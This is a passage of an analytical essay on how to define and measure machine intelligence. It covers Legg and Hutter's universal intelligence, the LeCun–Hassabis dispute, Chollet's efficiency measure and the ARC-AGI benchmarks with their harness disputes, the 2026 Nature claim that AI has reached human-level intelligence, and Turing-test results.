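The switcher is more than twice as intelligent as the repeater on the first machine and less than half as intelligent on the second, although neither agent has changed. If they do equally well in all other environments, those environments do not affect which ranks higher. Real programs would be longer, but the ranking depends only on the difference in length. A difference of three bits hardly matters when compressing a file of a million bits, but here it makes one environment count eight times as much as the other. A difference of 100 bits would make it count more than 10^30 times as much.

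Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of machine. They describe a world in which the agent's first action determines all its later rewards. The action AIXI would take first leads to "hell", where the reward is always 0, and any other action leads to "heaven", where it is always 1. A computer can simulate this world, so every machine gives it some weight, and they choose a machine that gives it nearly all the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores almost 0, and any agent that begins differently scores almost 1. For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, there is also a machine on which it scores very close to the maximum.

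AIXI always gets the top score if its hypotheses use the same machine as the scoring, but it can then behave absurdly. Leike and Hutter construct a machine that gives a large weight to a world in which departing from some fixed routine brings zero reward forever. AIXI follows the routine as long as it expects some reward from it, so it never finds out whether departing would really have that result. If the routine correctly predicts only a third of the digits in a sequence of zeros and ones, AIXI will also get only a third right, while random guessing would get about half.

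The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction, where it changes the number of mistakes only by a constant. A forecaster who wrongly predicts sun still finds out that it rained, but an agent that never opens a door may never learn what was behind it, so its initial assumptions can last forever.

Even rankings that seem clear can change with the choice of machine. Leike and Hutter prove that if one agent does better than another in some computable environment, it does worse in a different one. A machine that gives that second environment enough weight will reverse the ranking. For example, Deep Blue could outrank the simple learning program on a machine where chess is among the shortest programs.

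These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to single out natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation has no stable solution. Someone could require a short translator to and from a standard machine, but would then have to choose the standard. Legg and Hutter had hoped to escape the bias of human tests, whose results depend on which problems the testers include and how they weight them. Their formula includes every computable problem, but the weights still depend on the choice of machine, so Leike and Hutter call the resulting score "entirely subjective".

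The score is exact once someone has chosen a machine, so the formula meets Carnap's demand for exact rules, but different machines can give different rankings. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weights. The number puzzle is only weak support for the razor, because it shows which answer the testers count as correct, not whether preferring simple patterns leads to success in the world.

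The formula also takes the goal as given. The reward comes from the environment, so whoever specifies the environment also specifies the goal. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with treats. But treats work because the animal already wants food, and nothing in the formula corresponds to wanting. Leike and Hutter mention a version of AIXI that seeks the lowest possible reward. It needs as much foresight as AIXI, since avoiding all reward is as hard as collecting it, yet it has the lowest score of any agent. Universal intelligence therefore measures how well an agent serves a goal that someone else has set, and cannot explain why a person or a machine has one goal rather than another.

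### The dispute between LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. He argued that people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. He thinks we overlook this because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", though there are many that we cannot (quoted in Sullivan, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*). His favourite example is chess, which humans play badly compared with computers because they cannot remember enough possible continuations.

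Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it is learning to solve. But he argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He regards human brains and today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines that are general in this sense. He also found it amazing that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

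Hassabis is right that the two ideas differ. Legg, also a co-founder of DeepMind, had defined universal intelligence as performance across all computable environments, and a person can be bad at most of these and still learn law, carpentry and Greek. But the Turing machine is a poor test of generality. With unlimited time and memory, an old home computer could also learn anything computable by trying one program after another until one fitted the data. Hassabis's criterion would therefore count the home computer as general and could not rank it below a person. People seem general because of how much they can learn in a few decades with a limited memory, so the limits on time and memory that Hassabis sets aside are the ones that matter.

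The disagreement continued in 2026, and part of it is about forecasts that could turn out right or wrong however people define "general". LeCun has started a company to build "world models", systems that learn to predict how the physical world behaves. In February he told a summit in India that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level AI, the Hindustan Times reported in *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*. In May, Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder. Both men have money and reputation at stake in their forecasts.

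### Whether brains cover a vanishing fraction of problems

LeCun and three colleagues set out the case at length in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They distinguish two reasons for calling humans general. The first is that an ordinary educated adult can do many different things, such as planning, walking and abstract thinking. The second is that people can apparently train for any task, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. They consider both reasons circular, because both use the range of things humans do as the standard of generality, and humans are bound to meet that standard. They argue that evolution made us good at what our survival required, and that Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, seems brilliant only because we compare him with other humans.

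They answer the point about Turing machines by saying that real brains have finite memory, time and attention. The number of possible problems is so large that we can handle only an infinitesimal fraction of them, and we don't notice because we can't perceive our own blind spots.

The fraction is tiny even for a small problem, such as sorting the patterns on a panel of 60 lights into two groups. Each light is either on or off, so the panel can show about 10^18 patterns. Each pattern can go into either group, so there are about 2^(10^18) possible sorting rules. A brain that stored 10^16 bits could be in at most 2^(10^16) states, and could not represent more rules than it has states. It could therefore represent fewer than one in 2^(9 × 10^17) of the rules.

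Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. They summarise it as showing that no single algorithm works best for every problem. The theorem concerns search, but a small example from learning follows the same reasoning. A lamp has two switches, and an unknown rule determines whether it lights up for each of the four combinations. There are 16 possible rules. A learner tries three combinations and has to predict the fourth. Whatever it has seen, two rules still fit, one in which the fourth combination lights the lamp and one in which it doesn't. Averaged over all 16 rules, every learner is right half the time, whether it reasons carefully or always guesses "on".

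The weakness of both arguments is that they count every possible rule equally. Almost all of the rules for the 60 lights have no structure. Listing a rule's answer for every pattern would fill well over 100,000 one-terabyte disks, and fewer than one rule in a thousand can be written in a way that saves more than ten bits compared with that list. Someone who had studied half of the disks for a rule without structure would know nothing about the other half, so the only way to learn the rule would be to memorise the list. Nobody encounters such a problem in life, so neither humans nor any other learners lose anything by being unable to solve it. In a world where the sun rises again and unsupported objects fall, learners do better by looking for regularities, so the average over all the rules has little bearing on how well they do there.

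Legg and Hutter had already taken this into account. They left out environments that no computer could simulate, partly because most of them would have little structure for an agent to learn from, and they gave simple environments more weight. The no-free-lunch theorem does not apply to an average weighted this way, which is why one agent, AIXI, can score higher than all others. Goldfeder and colleagues therefore have little reason to use the theorem against definitions that cover everything computable. Their better argument is that no finite system could do well at all of these tasks, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as "not feasible". But Legg and Hutter were defining a scale, which can be useful even if no system can reach the top.

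However, the reply about structure does not show that humans are general, because many structured problems are still beyond us. Suppose someone scrambles the pixels in thousands of photographs of cats and dogs, all in the same way. The information is still there, and a learning program that ignores which pixels are neighbours would do as well as before, but a person would see only noise. Chess, planning a delivery route through hundreds of towns, and finding one's way by echoes are also structured problems, and they arise in practice. These examples support LeCun much better than the count of possible problems does. They show that humans are better at some structured problems than others, and that something else could be good at different ones.

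How well a system does in different environments depends largely on what it knows at the start. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents would do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. Google's driving system, for example, would be a safer driver than AIXI, but it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

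Humans are not equally good at everything, but they are still generalists in any ordinary sense. Sullivan reports the same objection from LeCun's opponents, who say that people need not be the best at every task to count as generalists, especially compared with a calculator. "General" is a comparative word, like "large". It makes sense to call humans more general than Deep Blue, because they can learn chess and much else, but less sense to ask whether they are general without saying which tasks count.

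### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI as the aim of the field. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks or to learn them, and by which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. They propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as the new aim. A system has it if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system acquires new skills.

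Emphasizing learning has two advantages. A system that can learn any of a thousand trades when needed does not have to master them all at once, so limited resources are less of an obstacle. Speed of learning also distinguishes two systems that now perform equally well if one took a week to reach that level and the other took a year. But the contrast with Legg and Hutter is smaller than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. They classify universal intelligence as a matter of doing rather than learning, but an agent in Legg and Hutter's framework usually has to discover what kind of environment it is in as it interacts, and it gets more reward if it learns quickly.

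It is hard to decide which tasks count. Suppose one system learns a new kind of protein problem in a day and a new household chore in a month, while another learns chores quickly and protein problems slowly. Which one adapts faster overall depends on how much each task matters. Importance now weights the tasks, as 2^(−K) did in Legg and Hutter's formula, and changing the weights can again reverse the ranking. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they have not precisely defined utility or how to determine a task's importance. They suggest economic value and agreement within society as candidates, and say their arguments largely don't depend on the choice.

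It is independent of their claim that humans are specialised, but the proposed measure needs it. They reject OpenAI's definition of AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, because testing it would require an ever-growing set of tasks. Confirming that a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do would require the same set. Testing a sample of tasks would help, but the result would depend on the collection the sample came from. They also don't say how to allow for what a system already knows. A system can learn a task in minutes because it learns well in general or because it has practised something almost identical. François Chollet's measure, which they call the closest to their own, tries to separate the two.

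"Important" has an advantage over K because it obviously expresses a judgement about what people need, whereas the choice of a reference machine looks like a technical detail. The judgement is also easy to make for a particular purpose. A hospital can list twenty tasks, decide how much each one matters, and time how long two systems take to learn them. It then has a ranking for those twenty tasks that other people can check and dispute.

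## The ARC tests and intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019), then at Google, proposed a way to tell a good learner from a system that has already practised something similar. He argued that skill alone reveals little about a machine, because its builders can increase that skill as much as they want by writing their own knowledge into the program or training it on more examples.

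He describes a program that stores game situations together with a good move for each. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and copies the move. With enough stored situations it could play any video game well, but storing more would never make it better at anything else. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota 2 trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. A few days after OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions had found reliable ways to win.

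Skill is better evidence of intelligence in humans than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, using abilities that also apply to other tasks. Deep Blue's engineers did that learning themselves and built the results into the machine. Chollet concluded that intelligence is how efficiently a system turns its prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it.

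### The formula and an example

For a single task, Chollet's formula comes down to

value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and a system's intelligence is the average of this over a chosen set of tasks. The full version also averages over the different courses of training that the system might go through. Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty are all measured against the length of one program, the shortest that performs the task at the required level.

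- Priors are the share of that program that the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives in training, as a multiple of the program's length. If a slow learner fails to absorb something and needs to see it again, it counts again.
- Generalisation difficulty is the share still missing for someone who has the starting state and the shortest program that handles all the training examples.
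- Scope is the set of tasks, and each task has a value that expresses how much skill at it matters.

Suppose a task has a value of 1, the shortest program for it is 1,000 bits long, and two systems learn to do it with 90% accuracy. Each starts with 100 of those bits. The quick learner sees 10 examples and gets 50 new bits from each, so its experience is 500 bits, or 0.5 times the program's length. The slow learner sees 10,000 examples, each with an average of 5 bits it has not yet absorbed, so its experience is 50,000 bits, or 50 times the program's length. A third system also needs only 10 examples, but its builders wrote 900 of the program's bits into it.

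| System | Examples | Skill | Generalisation difficulty | Priors | Experience | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 10 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.600 |
| Slow learner | 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 50 | 0.007 |
| Pre-programmed system | 10 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.047 |

All three would tie on an ordinary benchmark, but here the quick learner scores about 80 times as high as the slow one and 13 times as high as the pre-programmed one. The number of examples alone does not determine the score. The quick learner would score the same if it had been given another 9,990 examples after learning everything it needed from the first ten.

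The term for generalisation difficulty excludes tasks that a system could do by repeating what worked before. Chollet gives the example of points on a line, each labelled true or false. The point at −0.75 is false and the one at 0.15 is true, so one of the shortest rules that fits is "true if above zero". The next point, at −0.1, is true, so the rule fails. A longer program that remembers both points and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right. Legg and Hutter treated a preference for simple patterns as part of intelligence, whereas Chollet thinks that preparing for surprises takes a longer program.

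As with Legg and Hutter's formula, nobody can calculate exact scores for a real system, and the program lengths depend on the choice of reference machine. But Chollet uses the lengths in ratios, not as exponents, so the choice of machine matters much less when the programs are long. He lets whoever does the measuring choose the scope and the values, and calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective". For his own scope, he chooses the range of tasks that humans can learn.

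Under this definition, unlike in ordinary usage, a machine that could do everything from the start would have almost no intelligence, because it would have nothing left to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. Chollet wanted a definition that would guide research, and never claimed that his was the one true definition. It is an explication in Carnap's sense, in which he gives up some similarity to the everyday concept to separate learning from knowing.

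### From coloured grids to games

Since nobody can calculate the priors, Chollet recommended comparing only systems with similar priors and giving them the same small amount of experience. He built a test on this principle, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. In one of its puzzles, a diagonal line continues across a grid of coloured cells and rebounds when it hits a red obstacle. Test-takers must infer this rule from a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, then produce the "after" grid for a new case, including its size and the colour of every cell. They have three attempts and get no credit for an almost correct answer.

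The puzzles avoid words, digits and pictures of real objects. They rely on what some developmental psychologists think humans know from birth: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Chollet made 1,000 puzzles, each with its own rule, and kept 200 of them private.

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by having a computer search through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores stayed near or below that level until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). In that year's competition, a method that further trains a model on each puzzle it is trying to solve reached 53.5%. In December, OpenAI's o3, one of the first language models trained to reason at length before answering, reached 87.5%.

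The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. The format is the same, but the puzzles combine several rules or require several steps, and they take people about 300 seconds on average instead of 30. The winner of the 2025 competition, a small model from a team at Nvidia, solved 24%. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also scored above 90% on both.

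*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning, and then win a series of increasingly hard levels. The foundation released 25 games to the public, uses 55 to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. It made the private games harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

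The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a fairly good human who completed the same level on a first attempt. The foundation divides the human's number of actions by the player's and squares the result, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Later levels count for more. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a model won 60% of the games.

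The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished every level. But OpenAI estimates from the foundation's records of the public games that the average tester would have scored 48%.

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Alberto's newsletter *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists later scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% later that month. GPT-6 Astra had two scores on 3 September, 62.7% and 99.9%.

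### Two scores for one model

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software around a model that manages its memory, tools and attempts during a task. The foundation at first used as little harness as possible in its official test, because a harness can contain much of the solution. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying a few of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game and 0% on another. Without it, the model scored 0% on both. The foundation concluded that such results measure the skill of the people who built the harness.

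A bare harness can also lower a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its recent moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long. OpenAI switched on two settings from its own products, one that keeps the reasoning and one that summarises old material instead of dropping it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

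OpenAI's result shows that memory was a large part of the problem, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol is better than Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.2% on the harder private games. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings if the company did not develop them for the test and offers them to all its customers. He rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark.

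The foundation therefore tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises long histories. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning effort set to "none". TNW also admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra's 62.7% is still eight times Sol's score from two months earlier.

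The Standard score is fairer for ranking models from different companies, but the adapter score fits Chollet's definition better. In his 2019 formalism, an intelligent system includes its internal state and the procedure that updates that state after each step. Deleting the reasoning between moves removes part of the system, like making a person solve a maze while forgetting everything except a few notes. The adapter adds memory, and nothing in the foundation's description suggests that it adds knowledge of the games.

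OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model has reached the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3. That is true with the adapter, but with the Standard harness the model scores 37 points below the ceiling. The news site EconoTimes was still reporting the same two figures at the end of October 2026.

### What the rapid gains show

Astra's results are good evidence that it learns the rules of unfamiliar games quickly. With the adapter, and at its highest reasoning effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median for people who completed the level, so it excludes those who got stuck. The foundation found that once a model has learned how a game works, it plays about as efficiently as a human. It had expected machines to keep needing far more exploration than people, even after the machines could win. Astra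 also invented a compact notation for recording where objects were and which moves to make next.

Whether this is intelligence in Chollet's sense depends on the model's prior knowledge. His formula divides by two terms, priors and experience, and an action count measures only experience within the game. Everything Astra learned in training counts as priors when it starts a new game, and ARC-AGI-3 does not measure those. In 2019 Chollet wrote that a test built on innate human knowledge should not be used for AI systems with more extensive priors. Language models have such priors. The human testers also have them to some extent, since levels, lives and clickable objects are familiar to anyone who has played video games.

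The foundation believes that this has already distorted its earlier tests. A laboratory can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC format, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private puzzles are then only slightly new to the model. As evidence, the foundation cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which received one puzzle as a table of numbers. Its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours that ARC uses, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not how much that helped or whether Google intended it, and the foundation leaves both questions open.

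The evidence of targeted training is weaker for ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder considers such training plausible for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic developed after the format became public. On Witness, a private collection of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what data was used. In Chollet's terms, such training raises the priors and lowers the generalisation difficulty, so the same score would represent less intelligence. These results are for Opus 5 and may not apply to Astra.

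The tests may also measure something narrower than Chollet hoped. In 2019 he suggested that a program able to solve ARC at a human level could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. He called this "highly speculative" and compared it to the hope in the 1970s that a chess champion would need general intelligence. Models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, but the foundation wrote in its 2026 paper that reasoning models can automate work only where they have enough knowledge of the field and their answers can be checked exactly. If that is right, models solved ARC-AGI-1 without gaining the broad ability Chollet had suggested would come with it. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked after o3's success whether ARC was suitable for measuring intelligence at all, and concluded that o3 was not AGI.

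The test still had some predictive value. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 barely rose while laboratories relied on larger models and more text, then jumped when they trained models to reason. Those models later became useful programming agents. This is a single episode, and the foundation has an interest in describing it this way, but few other benchmarks showed the change so clearly.

### What cost adds

The foundation's *Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost, which reflects computing that action counts leave out. A model can reason for any length of time between two moves without losing points. A player that sees the rule at once can finish in the same number of actions as one that privately tests thousands of hypotheses, even though the second uses far more computing.

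GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. Most of that paid for their time. The foundation estimates that the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. Astra therefore needed fewer actions than people but much more money, so whether it counts as more efficient depends on which resource matters. Chollet wrote in 2019 that his formula could be extended to account for the computing, time and energy a system uses and the risk it takes.

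Runs with more reasoning sometimes cost less. With the Standard harness, Astra cost $49,791 with reasoning effort set to "none" and $26,098 at the maximum, and it scored much higher at the maximum. Prices are only a rough guide because companies can change them without changing the model.

### Whether the definition survives its test

ARC Prize writes of Astra that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and points out that its games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite goals. Its refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent with this definition, since 135 small games are a narrow sample of the skills people can acquire. ARC Prize also says it had already warned, when it launched ARC-AGI-3, that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

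The foundation is already planning harder tests, which may cover open-ended invention and AI systems that improve themselves. But if it decides every time a machine passes a test that the test was too narrow, no result could ever show that a machine is intelligent in Chollet's sense. Chollet answered the old complaint about moving goalposts by saying that critics had confused a skill with the process that produced it. That answer works for chess, but it is harder to apply to games that the model had never seen and learned in fewer moves than people did.

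Solving a test does not invalidate Chollet's definition, which distinguishes learning from knowing. The definition is also a better explanation than "solves problems like this one", because it separates a model that worked out a proof from one that had read it. But ranking systems by Chollet's measure requires an estimate of their priors, and the ARC tests have only tried to make priors irrelevant by choosing unfamiliar tasks. This becomes harder as laboratories train models on a wider range of material. His 2019 paper suggests another approach, in which developers train a system on one game and an independent examiner then measures how much practice it needs to master new variants the developers have never seen. For a language model, this would require the laboratory to disclose the model's training data.

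## The claim that AI has reached human-level intelligence

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* in February 2026, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it does. They consider skill sufficient evidence of intelligence if it covers enough fields, whereas Chollet would first need to know how the system acquired its skill. The lead author is the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, not the Joseph Chen who compared definitions of intelligence. His co-authors are Mikhail Belkin, who studies machine learning, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science, philosophy and policy.

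### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition, on which a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then require it to do well (depth) in several domains (breadth), such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. They don't say exactly how much breadth or depth is sufficient, but they give clear cases, such as humans, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which lack it despite calculating better than any human. According to the extracts in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they regard any exact threshold as arbitrary. That is a reasonable way to treat a vague word. People can agree that a two-metre man is tall without agreeing where tallness begins, although that doesn't settle whether a man of 1.78 metres is tall.

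Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California, writes that by the article's standard a generally intelligent system may make mistakes, be unable to do some tasks, and work quite differently from a brain, and that it need not surpass humans. Chen's reason is that no individual human knows everything or solves every problem. A physicist who cannot read Greek or compose a fugue is still generally intelligent.

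They sort their evidence into levels. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and reasons competently about creative and practical matters. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They hold that the best language models have reached the expert level. They don't require a machine to go beyond that level, because few humans do.

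Chen and colleagues infer intelligence from this evidence by inference to the best explanation, the reasoning a doctor uses to conclude that a child with a rash and a fever has measles. We judge other people's intelligence the same way, without looking inside their heads. We talk to them, watch them solve problems, and conclude that they are intelligent because luck or rote learning would explain their success less well. Chen and colleagues want the same standard for machines, and add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the models now provide.

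The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises people who claim that AI has reached human-level intelligence for slipping from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". This matters because "general" can simply mean "not narrow". A model that drafts contracts, corrects programs and explains poems is plainly more general than a chess computer, and Olympiad medals are good evidence of generality in this sense. It is much harder to show that a model can do almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can. Someone would have to go through the tasks and look for those that models fail.

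### Their answers to objections

Critics often point out that language models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but they are assuming that intelligence is the skill a learner ends up with. Chollet would ask which player would pick up a new game faster. Chen and colleagues therefore rely on one definition of intelligence without showing that Chollet's is wrong.

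Others say that general intelligence needs a body. Chen and colleagues call this requirement an anthropocentric bias. Their counterexamples are Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and an imaginary alien who talks to us by radio. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous, finds the charge of bias puzzling because their own definition is anthropocentric. Moving hands and legs takes a good deal of brainwork, so an alien that never moves may lack some of the abilities the definition refers to. Chen and colleagues could reply that motor control is not a cognitive task, or that the words "almost all" in their definition allow for this exception. Either reply is defensible, but the verdict then depends on which tasks someone counts as cognitive.

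They grant that today's models do not set their own goals or act unprompted. But they think the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately when asked and otherwise does nothing, would still be intelligent. In the same discussion, Will Conner objects that a generally intelligent system might have to form new goals in new situations, and that an example of something intelligent doesn't settle what general intelligence requires.

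Chen and colleagues respond to the complaint that models confidently state falsehoods by pointing out that people also have false memories and cognitive biases. Elisa Freschi answers that the models' mistakes can be completely different in kind from ours. Both points are sound. An intelligent being can make mistakes, but anyone who relies on a model has reason to care what kind of mistakes it makes as well as how many, because we know roughly where other people are likely to go wrong and may not know this about a model.

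Some critics call the models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they recombine patterns from their training text without understanding it, and so must fail on really new problems. The unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against this prediction. It is also hard to say which problems are really new. A commenter on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* notes that nearly everything a large network encounters is new in some respect. Suppose a problem has 1,000 independent features, each with a 99% chance of lying within the range the network has seen. The chance that all of them do is 0.99^1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

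### The imitation game

In a 1950 paper, Alan Turing proposed his test as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each of which tries to convince the interrogator that it is the human. The machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person. Turing wrote little in the paper about intelligence as such, and Kenny Easwaran points out on Daily Nous that the word occurs only once after the title.

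Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, played the game with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited online. (This is Benjamin Bergen, not the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* article.) Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with both witnesses on a split screen, then had to choose. The median game consisted of eight messages. Across 1,023 games, the interrogators mistook the machine for the human at these rates:

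| Machine witness | Games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a slightly nerdy 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, never ends a sentence with a full stop and doesn't know much about the world. GPT-4.5 won twice as often with these instructions as without them. Jones and Bergen see no reason to credit the prompt's writers instead of the model, since the ease with which it adapts is part of what makes it flexible. They have a point about flexibility, but the score doesn't measure intelligence, since it rose when the same model pretended to know less.

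A perfect imitation of a human would win half the games in a Turing test. GPT-4.5 won more than half, so it fitted the interrogators' idea of a human better than the real humans did. ELIZA won some games because interrogators thought an AI would not be so rude. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Those who took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity were among the most accurate, so a model that displayed its expert-level abilities would risk being identified as an AI.

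Jones and Bergen conclude that the Turing test measures humanlikeness and is at best indirect evidence of intelligence. It does show that a model can stand in for a stranger in a short chat without the other person noticing. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that longer games, expert interrogators or rewards for correct answers might produce different results.

### Whether behaviour is enough

In his comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin revives an old objection to defining intelligence by behaviour. A large enough look-up table could hold a suitable reply to every possible conversation, yet nobody would call the table intelligent. Such a table could not exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 strings of 100 words, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin considers the size irrelevant, because the example shows that producing the right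 replies is not the same as being intelligent. He is right that behaviour cannot define intelligence. But intelligence can still be inferred as the best explanation of a machine's behaviour, since an impossible table cannot explain what any real machine does.

Maudlin also argues that such an inference must use all the available evidence. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple grew on a tree, but a glance would not be enough if she knew that many people were making things that look like fruit. Similarly, the fact that engineers built a language model to produce humanlike text is relevant evidence.

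The correlations between human abilities support him. A student who wins a mathematics olympiad can almost certainly compare two decimals as well, but the same inference has failed for some language models. People can therefore draw different conclusions about a person and a model from the same result without being biased against machines. These conclusions differ less as researchers test more abilities directly, because less is left to infer.

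In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) goes further and objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and language models as comparable black boxes and judge them by their output. He thinks only the human mind is a black box, because nobody fully understands how it produces thought and no rival explanation is available. Engineers built language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), and he thinks this mechanism explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence. He argues that to establish AGI, someone would have to show that the known mechanism cannot fully account for what a system does.

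No computer could meet this condition, since everything it does follows from its program and its inputs. The condition would also imply that people were no longer intelligent once neuroscientists had fully explained the brain. "Predicting the next token" describes the network's task without specifying how the network does it. The network may predict the tokens of a proof by recalling the proof or by working out each step. Leon Bergen, quoted by Johnson, says researchers lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

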